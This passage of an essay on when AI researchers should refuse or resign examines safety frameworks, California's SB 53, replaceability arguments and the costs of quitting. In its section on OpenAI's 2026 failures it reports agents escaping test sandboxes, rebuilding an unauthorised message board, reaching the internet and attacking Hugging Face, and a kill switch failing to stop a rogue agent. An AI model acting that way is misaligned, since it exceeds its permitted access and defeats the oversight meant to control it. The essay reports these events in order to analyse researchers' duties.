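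Under these laws, Ingrid's position may depend on where her company wrote down the two checks. The accountants' rules on illegal conduct would not cover a company that broke only its own safety rules. But if her company included the checks in the framework it published under SB 53, starting the run without them is illegal. If they appear only in an internal manual, starting without them may be lawful. SB 53 requires a framework to cover the decision to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, but does not list any checks that must come before training.

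The legal test is clearer for Helen, who writes the safety report. SB 53 bars a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. If her manager wants the report to state that both checks were complete before training began, she can check that claim against Tomas's records without estimating any risk.

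A breach of law works well as a trigger for the duty because management cannot waive the law. But it would not cover much of what worries researchers. SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk, so a company could publish a weak framework, follow it and lawfully train a very dangerous model. The European duty to mitigate risk is broader, but a researcher would find it harder to tell when her company had broken it.

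### A standard that the employer can change

A company's own framework can be more specific than the law, and its researchers usually know it better than they know the law. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A researcher could have resolved to leave if Anthropic broke that promise.

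In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

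The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, which it defines as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies in a close race against careless competitors. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but it did not promise to use that freedom, so a researcher could not accuse it of breaking a promise if it doesn't.

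The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think the rewrite amounts to breaking its commitments. Anthropic can reply that it changed the policy openly, with its board's approval, and explained why. Not all later changes have loosened the policy. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. But the researcher with the personal rule would still have a problem, because training that would have broken the policy on 23 February might have complied with it two days later, although the danger was the same.

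SB 53 does little to solve this problem. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. If Ingrid's company removed the two checks from its framework on Thursday, it could apparently start the run on Friday and explain the change the following month.

Researchers could deal with this by treating a rule as still in force if the company weakened it just to avoid breaking it. Similarly, Anthropic promises in its policy to strive not to make the goals in its safety roadmap less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". The timing of an amendment would be useful evidence. Researchers would have more reason to be suspicious if Ingrid's company dropped a check the day before it would have delayed a run than if the company dropped one after months of discussion because a better test was available.

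Some breaches are also too small to require a researcher to resign. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of safety evaluations three days late, and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for bringing out what a model can do. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. A breach of the framework should create a duty to refuse or leave only if it removes a real protection against serious harm and management knowingly leaves it uncorrected.

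### An overruled safety decision

Suppose Tomas's job includes deciding whether a model is safe enough to train. He says no, and the manager orders the run anyway. That decision triggers any duty Ingrid has to refuse or leave, and the trigger does not depend on her company's framework or the law. The engineers' code has a similar rule for engineers whose judgement is overruled.

However, safety researchers disagree with one another, and a company could hardly train anything if every objection counted as a decision. The trigger is clearer if the company has given a particular person the authority to stop a run. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, its staff on duty are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. If a manager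 ordered them to let the activity continue, everyone involved would know that the manager had overruled a safety decision.

A company can avoid this trigger by giving nobody such authority, or by giving it to the person who sets the deadlines. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, jointly make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must also approve the risk report if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks. Staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy, but a disagreement about how dangerous a model is may not count as a breach.

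### OpenAI's failures in 2026

A single failure may be a mistake, whereas a lawyer's duty to withdraw begins when the client persists. OpenAI's record in 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell a mistake from persistence. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's agents broke out of their isolated test environments and into Hugging Face's systems in July. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to exploit security flaws, with fewer safeguards than it uses in its products.

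In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. They fixed the flaws they knew about, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board and were online again, and over the next few days they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July. The company had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

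Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. The account of what staff missed in May comes mainly from OpenAI. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

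After the attack, OpenAI locked away the model chiefly responsible, paused some training of models intended for release and moved staff to safety and security work. It also required the monitoring for training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. When it published its account on 26 August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. According to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters in September that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than the best it had released.

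In these events, OpenAI looks more like a company trying to correct a fault than like a client who hears a lawyer's objection and carries on. A professional duty to refuse or leave depends on what the people in charge knew about the agents' misbehaviour and what they did about it, because the misbehaviour is not in itself misconduct by the company. In July they did not know enough, partly because a warning had not reached them, and afterwards they accepted costly delays.

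But according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, when David Robinson left OpenAI he cited both the July attack and a more recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. He argued that the company fixes safety problems only after they emerge. If he is right, prompt repairs could be part of the problem, because they let the company return to the same way of working until the next failure. That may be tolerable when a failure exposes some passwords, but not when the harm could be irreversible. In a reply that thezvi quotes, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct". He added that practices that worked a year earlier were no longer enough for the new models, which suggests that the company had fallen behind rather than knowingly done wrong.

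A researcher inside OpenAI may be able to find out why the kill switch failed, which outsiders cannot. If staff tested it properly and it still did not work, the failure was technical. If a manager skipped the tests to save time, even after the July attack had shown what the agents could do, the case for calling the company's conduct persistent would be much stronger.

### The researcher's own estimate

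Some researchers think the work is too dangerous even if their company follows every rule. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligence aligned with human aims and was "not clearly on track" to have one. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, Nolan reports. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

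The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* objects that subjective probabilities of unprecedented events "are not measurements", and points out that many serious researchers give much lower figures, some effectively zero. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain hundreds of times can check whether it rained about 10% of the time. Nobody can check an extinction forecast this way. If humanity survives the decade, a researcher who said 10% and one who said 0.1% can both claim to have been right.

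The estimates also cover AI as a whole, while Ingrid has to decide about one run. She might think the overall danger is 10% and that her run adds almost nothing to it. But even a tiny increase in the risk of killing everyone could be a strong reason to refuse, so the lack of a test does not entitle her to ignore the danger.

Personal estimates have a worse defect as the trigger for a professional duty. Such a duty is supposed to bind everyone in the same position, but people doing the same work can estimate its risk differently. Suppose researchers had to leave if they put the risk above 5%. Hubinger would have to go, while a colleague who did the same work and had never thought about the risk could stay. The rule would remove the people who worry most and give everyone else a reason to keep their estimates low or private.

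Such an estimate can still give an individual a moral reason to leave. It could also lead to a better trigger if the company had to make and defend its own estimate. In its policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when it thinks its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, and to explain why it believes the benefits justify them. Its staff receive the unredacted report. If the company concluded that a model was very dangerous and trained its successor anyway, researchers could examine the reasoning together instead of comparing private estimates.

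### When one person's mistake is enough

Judging alone is also risky when many people have the power to act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take some step on behalf of everyone. All of them want what is best overall, but each may misjudge whether the step is a good idea. If it is a bad idea, one person who overestimates its value is enough to make it happen. A larger group is more likely to contain such a person.

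If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of making this mistake, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them makes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose Friday's run is safe, and 20 people know enough to judge it. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is unsafe. If they judge independently, the chance that all 20 get it right is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one gets it wrong is about 64%. In practice they would talk to one another and see the same test results. If that makes them tend to be right or wrong together, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is lower, but their agreement is also weaker evidence that they are right.

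This matters most if the mistaken person discloses something. If one of the 20 researchers publishes confidential details of the model, the other 19 cannot take them back. If she only refuses to start the run, the others can go ahead without her, and the company loses one person's help on one task. Bostrom and colleagues recount how the physicist Joseph Rotblat first kept quiet about the possibility of an atomic bomb, then confided in colleagues, a disclosure that set off Britain's bomb project. He later withdrew his own help by leaving the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, which continued without him.

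The same problem arises when one person's refusal can stop everyone. Bostrom and colleagues treat "spoiling" a joint project as the same situation in reverse. If any of the 20 could halt the run, they would wrongly halt about two-thirds of safe runs. Requiring a second person to agree would reduce this to 26%, and requiring three people would reduce it to 8%. But the company would then miss more real dangers. If a run is unsafe in a way that each person has a 10% chance of noticing, at least one of the 20 will notice 88% of the time, but three or more will notice only 32% of the time. Since a mistaken halt might delay work by a week and a missed escape might be irreversible, it makes sense to let one person pause a run but require more agreement before anyone publishes its details.

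The curse also applies to the people who want to go ahead. If the run is unsafe, and each of 20 colleagues who could start it has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, there is the same 64% chance that somebody starts it. Similarly, the most optimistic of several competing companies may determine how much risk everyone faces.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence and reasoning where they can. Someone who still disagrees with everyone else should ask why nobody else who saw the same evidence was as worried. This gives Ingrid a reason to show Tomas's records to a few colleagues before she contacts anyone outside the company. She has less reason to defer to them if they fear for their jobs or their shares, because their silence is then weak evidence of what they believe. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues against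 the general advice to conform, noting that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support it.

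## If a less careful person will take the job, is it wrong to leave?

Suppose Ingrid shows Tomas's records to her colleagues, and they agree that starting the run on Friday would be reckless. They may still urge her to stay, because whoever replaces her might care less about safety. The philosopher Bernard Williams considered a similar argument in a 1973 essay against utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences.

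### The chemist and the keener rival

Williams imagined a chemist named George, who has just finished his doctorate and cannot find a job. The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* adds that George is in poor health and that his wife has to work, which strains the family because they have small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist isn't keen on it either, but points out that the research will go on without George and that another candidate would pursue it with far more zeal.

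According to Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams' "Against Utilitarianism"*, utilitarianism seems to imply that George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams thought George nevertheless had a strong moral reason to refuse.

Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) divides Williams's criticism into two parts. The first is that utilitarianism makes people responsible for too much, including what others do. If George refused, it would make him as responsible for the rival's work as if he had done it himself. The second, which Williams emphasised more, concerns integrity, or acting in accord with one's deepest commitments. George would have to set aside a conviction central to his life merely because someone else was willing to act against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia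 of Philosophy describes much of Williams's work as an attempt to explain how moral theories can avoid alienating people from their deepest values.

Williams didn't think that integrity always outweighs consequences. In a companion case, Jim can shoot one prisoner or watch another man kill twenty. Williams supposed that the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, but objected that utilitarianism made the answer too obvious. If Ingrid could prevent a catastrophe by staying, her position might be closer to Jim's than to George's.

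Integrity is also a poor basis for a professional duty, because it depends on what each person is committed to. A chemist who believed that chemical weapons deter wars would not have George's reason to refuse. Ingrid has built AI models for years and objects only to how her company is building this one. But integrity may give her a good defence if her colleagues claim that she has a duty to stay, because they would be asking her to keep doing work she believes is wrong, for as long as the company can find someone worse to replace her.

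### "Someone else will do it"

Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, examined the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" alongside others that treat one person's act as insignificant. Most people are reluctant to take this excuse very seriously, but Glover thought it very hard to challenge, especially for anyone who judges acts mainly or entirely by the difference they make.

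One of Glover's best-known examples concerns people who each do a tiny part of a harm. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, and each bandit steals one person's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, although the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover answers that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm to each villager, even if nobody could notice that share on its own.

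That is a good reply to a researcher who thinks her part in a large training run is too small to matter, but it doesn't answer the claim that someone else would replace her. If another bandit is waiting to replace any who drops out, the villagers lose all their beans whatever one bandit decides.

"Someone else will do it" is a weaker claim than "someone worse will do it". If an equally careful colleague would start Friday's run, Ingrid's refusal may be pointless, but it does no harm. Her refusal makes things worse only if the colleague would run it more dangerously, for instance by missing a warning she would have noticed. Anyone who argues that leaving is wrong because of who comes next therefore needs a reason to think the successor would be less careful.

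### Working out the difference

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) compares what a person does in a job with what a replacement would do. Suppose Sophie, a charity doctor, saves ten lives a week. A slightly less efficient replacement would have saved nine, so the difference she makes is one life a week.

MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harmful jobs. In his example, Sophie works as an engineer at an oil company and gives much of her pay to charity. She may make nobody worse off, because another engineer would have caused at least as much pollution, and people threatened by climate change would want her to take the job. MacAskill also points to Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than a replacement would have.

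MacAskill asked what people have most altruistic reason to do and set aside what they are obliged to do. He also declined to defend working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard to donate the money. So even on his account, a researcher has to ask how wrong the work is as well as who else would do it. Someone who thinks her work has a real chance of killing everyone may find it hard to compare it with ordinary engineering at an oil company.

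For a researcher who is thinking of leaving, the comparison with a replacement is only part of the calculation. The job may stand empty for a while, and her departure may influence colleagues, possible recruits and the public:

change in risk = (risk with the replacement − risk with the researcher) + effect of the empty post − reduction in risk through the effect on other people

Suppose Tomas is thinking of leaving. The figures here are invented. With Tomas in his job, the company has a 4.0% chance of a serious failure each year. With a less careful replacement, the chance is 4.5%. If he resigns quietly, the company replaces him at once, and nobody else changes their behaviour, then his leaving raises the yearly risk by half a percentage point.

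If he resigns publicly, he might persuade the company or a government to adopt reforms that reduce the risk by 2 points. Leaving adds half a point of risk, so he breaks even if the chance of reform is 25%. If the chance is only 10%, the expected reduction is 0.2 points, and resigning raises the expected risk by 0.3 points overall.

An empty post can raise the chance of success that the reforms need to make up for Tomas's departure. If the company takes three months to replace him and keeps training models at a yearly risk of 5% in the meantime, his departure adds about 0.63 percentage points of risk in the first year. The reforms would then need a 31% chance of success to offset that within the year. But if the company delays its next training run until it has replaced him, the empty post might reduce the risk.

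The result also depends on how long each effect lasts. If Tomas would have left in two years anyway, leaving now does about 1 point of harm in total. Reforms that last five years would prevent about 10 points, so a 10% chance of achieving them is enough to offset that harm. If he would have stayed for five more years and the reforms would last only one, leaving does 2.5 points of harm, and the reforms would prevent only 2 even if they were certain to happen.

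Small changes in his guess about his replacement matter just as much. If the replacement would be as careful as Tomas, any chance of reform favours leaving publicly. If the yearly risk with the replacement would be 5.5%, he needs a 75% chance of reform to justify leaving. He can't measure risk finely enough to tell these cases apart, so the calculation is most useful for showing what he would have to believe to justify either choice.

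### Reasons to distrust the answer

Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, argues that comparing a worker only with their replacement is inadequate, because one replacement leads to another. If Tomas's company replaces him with a safety researcher from a competitor, the competitor has a vacancy, which it may fill from a university. Tomas also takes his skills to his next job. If he does equally useful safety work there, the world loses less than his old company does.

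In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours corrected the impression it had given of how much replaceability matters. It advised readers to question anyone who claims they will have little impact because they are replaceable, and thought such claims need much more detailed analysis to be convincing. People who suit a job particularly well are probably not very replaceable. 80,000 Hours also suggested asking a potential employer what it would do if it could not hire you. Tomas could ask his manager who would take over the checks and whether that person could delay a run.

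The person making the calculation may also want a particular answer. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, responding to MacAskill's ideas about working in finance, observes that people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do but less burdened by harm, because they share responsibility for it with others. Tomas could easily give himself full credit for every problem he finds and blame "the industry" for the models his company builds. If he has unvested equity, he also has a financial reason to assume his replacement would be careless.

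### Why a capability researcher may get the opposite answer

Ingrid is good at making models more powerful, so a less able replacement might make the company safer by slowing it down. Suppose the yearly risk is 4.0% while she works there. Her replacement is less careful, which adds 0.1 percentage points, but also less skilled, which delays dangerous models and subtracts 0.3. Her leaving therefore lowers the risk to 3.8%, even if she says nothing in public and achieves no reform. If the company left her post empty, it would slow down further.

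George's case differs because his rival would do more of the dangerous work. If the person waiting for Ingrid's job is both more talented and more reckless, she has the same reason to stay as George has to accept his job. Staying can also reduce the overall danger if she is the only person on the team who objects when managers skip safety checks. She would have to judge whether her objections reduce the danger by more than her skill increases it.

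MacAskill's argument works best if the harm would happen anyway, so it is weaker for researchers with rare skills. If Ingrid invents a training method that nobody else would have found for two years, her replacement would not have caused the harm it does in that time. MacAskill thinks a large enough benefit can sometimes justify causing such harm as a side effect, but a slight benefit cannot. In his example, it does not seem right to bomb a factory to save 101 people if the bombing also kills 100 civilians.

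If Ingrid's company is more careful than its competitors, slowing it down by leaving might increase the total danger, as Anthropic argues about one company pausing alone. The danger would increase further if she joined a competitor to do the same work. But any company can claim to be the most careful, and Ingrid has just watched hers prepare to skip two checks.

### Who takes on a client after an auditor resigns?

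Auditing offers some evidence about who replaces those who leave, because US companies must report auditor resignations. *Auditor resignations and the market for audit services* (Raghunandan and Rama, 1999) compared 156 resignations with 375 dismissals by clients. The six largest accounting firms were less likely to take over after a resignation than after a dismissal, even when the researchers accounted for other signs that a client might draw its auditor into a lawsuit. The difference was especially large for clients in financial trouble.

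Other studies also suggest that riskier clients are more likely to end up with smaller audit firms. Shu (2000), in *Auditor resignations*, found that companies were more likely to hire a small auditor after a resignation if their risk of litigation had risen. *Evidence on the association between financial restatements and auditor resignations* reports the same tendency among companies that had made relatively severe corrections to their accounts. *Earnings volatility and auditor risk assessments* reports it among the quarter of companies with the most volatile earnings, after one of the four largest audit firms had resigned.

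A smaller firm isn't necessarily less careful, however. *An Ex Post Examination of Auditor Resignations* (Catanach et al., 2011) followed companies after their auditors resigned. Those that moved to smaller audit firms had weaker long-run finances, survived for less time and had more adverse outcomes than those that moved to the largest firms. But they were also riskier on several measures, according to *Auditor Resignations and the Importance of Monitoring Client Acceptance Risk* (Irving and Walker, 2012), a summary of the same research. The largest firms may have turned down the companies most likely to fail, in which case the new auditors did not cause the failures.

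The same problem would affect a study of AI companies. If a company had more accidents after its most careful researchers left, their departure might have caused the accidents, or they might have left because they saw the company becoming more dangerous. *Auditor resignation and risk factors* (2015) found that in the three years after an auditor resigned, clients were more likely to face class-action lawsuits, have internal control problems and lose their listing on a national stock exchange. The study treats these outcomes as evidence of the risks auditors had considered when they resigned.

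Losing an auditor can be costly for a client even if it finds another. Shu found that clients' share prices fell when their auditors resigned. Rama and Read (2006), in *Resignations by the big 4 and the market for audit services*, compared resignations before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The four largest firms resigned from more clients in 2003 than in 2001, and the clients they left in 2003 were in less financial difficulty. Clients that moved to a smaller firm in 2001 paid significantly lower fees than before, but by 2003 this discount had disappeared. When another of the four took over, fees rose more in 2003 than in 2001. So replacing one of the largest firms became more expensive for clients when those firms all became more cautious.

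Ingrid's company would face less pressure of this kind. It doesn't have to report her resignation, and if she leaves quietly, investors may never learn that anything was wrong. Unlike an auditor's successor, her replacement has no right to be told about the two checks. If the company's rules allow it, she can partly make up for this by recording the problem where her replacement will find it.

### How easily can a company replace an AI researcher?

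The answer depends on whether the company has to replace someone for one task or permanently. If Ingrid refused to start Friday's run, her manager could find someone else within the hour. If she left, finding someone who knows the company's models as well as she does might take months, so the fact that someone else would start the run doesn't mean that someone else could soon do her job.

The enormous pay that Curi reports suggests that the best researchers are scarce, since companies would have little reason to offer it if the next candidate were nearly as good. But companies make those offers for what a researcher can add to their models, and someone who is very hard to replace in that respect may be no more careful than anyone else. Most researchers also earn far less, and a company may have many applicants for a junior post.

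Some safety researchers had no direct successor. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and spread its work among other research groups, with co-founder John Schulman in charge of alignment research. Schulman left for Anthropic that August. Miles Brundage, who had advised on how ready OpenAI and the world were for human-level AI, left in October, and the company disbanded his AGI Readiness team too.

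These cases differ from one in which a less careful person takes over the same job. When a safety researcher leaves, losing the whole team may be worse than getting a mediocre successor. But Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to do similar work, so some of what OpenAI lost went to a competitor. It's also unclear how much the departures contributed to the loss of the team. When Leike resigned, he complained that his team had struggled to get enough computing power, which suggests that OpenAI was already giving the work less support than he thought it needed.

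If AI systems do more of the research, companies will probably find it easier to replace people whose work the systems can do. A newcomer could use them to learn an unfamiliar codebase, and a manager might not need a person to start a run at all. Leaving would then do less to slow the company down.

As a company automates its research, the people who decide what the AI systems work on and check the results could become harder to replace. If Tomas is one of only three people who understand how the company tests its models for escape, the company may depend on him more once it has automated everything around him. Automation could therefore give him more reason to stay, while weakening the capability researcher's claim that her departure slows anything down. But if the company also leaves the checking to AI systems, he will become easier to replace too.

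### An excuse that everyone can use

Suppose 20 people at Ingrid's company could start the run, and all of them think it is wrong. Each excuses starting it by reasoning that if she refuses, one of the other 19 will do it. Each may be right, but only because the others reason the same way. If all 20 rejected this excuse, none of them would start the run, and the excuse would be false.

This shows that the excuse depends on how other people behave, which Ingrid may be able to influence. It doesn't show that she can stop the run by refusing alone, because she has to decide on Friday, when she may have good reason to expect that a colleague will give in. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) explains that Glover used the term "spirals" for cases in which an act that seems to make no difference does make one by affecting other people. He thought that acts of moral independence weaken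 the social pressure on others. A colleague who was about to start the run might hesitate after seeing Ingrid refuse.

Fairness may also give a researcher reason to refuse. Glover contrasted someone who stops helping to push a car, so that the others have to push harder, with someone who doesn't vote, which gives nobody else more work. A critic could reply that leaving one's share to others is unfair even if it gives them no extra work. If Ingrid's colleagues had agreed to refuse together and she started the run because the plan would probably fail anyway, they could reasonably accuse her of letting them down. Without a workable agreement, fairness gives her less reason to refuse.

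### When the careful leave first

Researchers who worry most about safety have the strongest reason to leave, so a company may gradually lose the people most likely to object. Suppose a team of ten includes five people who would insist on finishing the safety checks, and their manager gives way only if at least three object. If two of the five leave, the remaining three can still stop him, but if a third leaves, the last two can't. Each of the first two departures seems harmless on its own, but together they leave the team with no objector to spare.

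A rule that simply told the most worried researchers to leave would therefore be dangerous. But a rule that told careful people to stay whenever their replacements would be less careful would also have a serious flaw. A company could strengthen their reason to stay by recruiting reckless people, so leaving would become harder to justify as the company got worse. Williams noticed something similar about George, who has more reason to take the job the more zealous his rival is.

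Careful researchers who stay may become less careful over time. MacAskill considers the objection that someone who takes a lucrative job for good reasons might gradually adopt her colleagues' selfish values. He suggests that she publicly declare her intentions at the start, so that abandoning them would be embarrassing. A researcher could tell friends or colleagues what she hopes to change at the company and by when. If Tomas has promised them he will leave unless he gets the authority to delay unsafe runs within a year, he can't keep extending the deadline without anyone noticing.

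### Can someone be complicit in work that would have happened anyway?

A getaway driver is still to blame for helping to commit a robbery, even if the robbers had another driver ready. Similarly, on Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, being easy to replace might reduce Ingrid's blame for a reckless run but would not remove it.

When the older professions forbid an act, they forbid it even if someone else will do it. Daniel must withdraw even if the next lawyer will have fewer scruples, and Amira must refuse the guard even if he will then ask a doctor who cares less about the prisoner. If these duties lapsed whenever someone worse was available, the rest of a profession would be allowed to do anything its least scrupulous members were willing to do.

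But those prohibitions cover particular acts, so people can still weigh consequences when deciding whether to keep a job. Amira can refuse the guard and keep her post. Tomas can likewise refuse to record an unfinished check as complete and stay because his replacement would run worse tests, though that reason for staying would not justify falsifying results. For Ingrid, refusing particular acts is harder to separate from leaving, because if the company's whole approach to training is reckless, much of her ordinary work contributes to it. To justify staying, she would need strong evidence that she makes the company safer, not just the possibility that her successor would be worse.

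## What does refusing or resigning cost, and what does the law protect?

A researcher may accept that her company is reckless and that a replacement would do no worse, yet still object that she would lose too much by resigning. The strength of this objection depends on what she would lose and how much of it the law would protect.

### Shares, visas and careers

AI companies pay researchers partly in shares, which vest (become the employee's own) in stages. Suppose Ingrid's company promised her 4,000 shares over four years, and each is worth $1,000. After a year she owns 1,000 of them, worth $1 million. If she resigns, she loses the other 3,000, worth $3 million. If the share price had doubled, resigning would cost her $6 million, but she would leave with $2 million. So a rising share price makes resigning more expensive but also makes it easier to live without the salary.

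In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and to keep that promise secret, or risk losing their vested equity, which they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had left in April without signing, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He estimated that this was about 85% of what his family owned. After the Vox report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI dropped the terms, released most former employees from their promise and let Kokotajlo keep his equity.

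The threat could do harm even if OpenAI never carried it out. Outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because of what they had signed or because they had no complaints, so their silence was poor evidence that the company was safe.

Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested shares when he quit Anthropic after four months, because employees must stay for six before any shares vest, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. How much he lost is unclear, but it could be a lot. Anthropic's stock market offering in November 2026 valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and it ended its first day of trading at $1.3 trillion, The Standard (2026) reports.

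Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and has not disclosed their value. At Stanford University on 9 November, he agreed that they were "blood money" but said he liked money, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. A few days later, after people mocked him online, he pledged to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations. So when he left Anthropic, he still had a stake that might make him rich, whereas Kokotajlo had risked most of his family's wealth. Kokotajlo came much closer to facing a loss that might excuse a person from acting.

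Foreign researchers may also lose the right to stay in the country. A worker on an H-1B visa, the main US visa for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, obtain a different immigration status or leave. If Ingrid has such a visa, resigning could mean taking her children out of school and moving abroad, even if she has enough savings to stay longer.

How much leaving harms a researcher's career depends partly on why she leaves. California does not enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so a skilled researcher who objects only to her own company may soon find similar pay elsewhere. If she thinks every frontier AI company is reckless, she would also have to refuse the best-paid jobs open to her. Some people do find work after a public dispute with an employer. The Spokesman-Review reports in *Musk's xAI accused of illegally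 firing engineer who raised safety concerns* that Devin Kim, who claims that Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed him for raising safety concerns, became president of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Kim had held a senior post, however, and a junior researcher could not count on a similar offer.

Researchers who resign also lose influence. Coxon told his Stanford audience that he might have achieved more by staying to do safety research. But this loss mostly harms the people the researcher might have protected. It matters when comparing the researcher with a replacement, but it doesn't show that a duty to leave would demand too much of the researcher.

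### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

A researcher can also lose a job without resigning or refusing anything. On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had all been posting on X about the dangers of AI. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that Korbak had written on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

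Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* relays The Wall Street Journal's account of the investigation into the researchers. It reportedly began after a September article about OpenAI's model Astra, whose design was said to improve performance while making the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and then to show their chats on the messaging app Signal.

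Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces OpenAI's statement of 9 October in full. OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a serious breach of trust. It did not describe the breach, but said it went beyond anything in the open letter they had published. It denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, and said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns.

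The researchers deny leaking the design to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond the scope of their jobs. Wang wrote that OpenAI had given her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting and that she later asked IT staff to remove that access, but they did not. She opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately. OpenAI then cited her access to the inbox as the reason for dismissing her. Korbak wrote that OpenAI blamed the way he had communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was his job. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

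Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these accounts whether it punished a leak, a series of careless mistakes or dissent. The company has not published its evidence, and the researchers have an incentive to present their conduct favourably. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the leak accusations "now seem to be false", but it offers no evidence. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that in April 2024 OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers over an alleged leak. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, disputed the accusation and said the document he had shared with outsiders was harmless.

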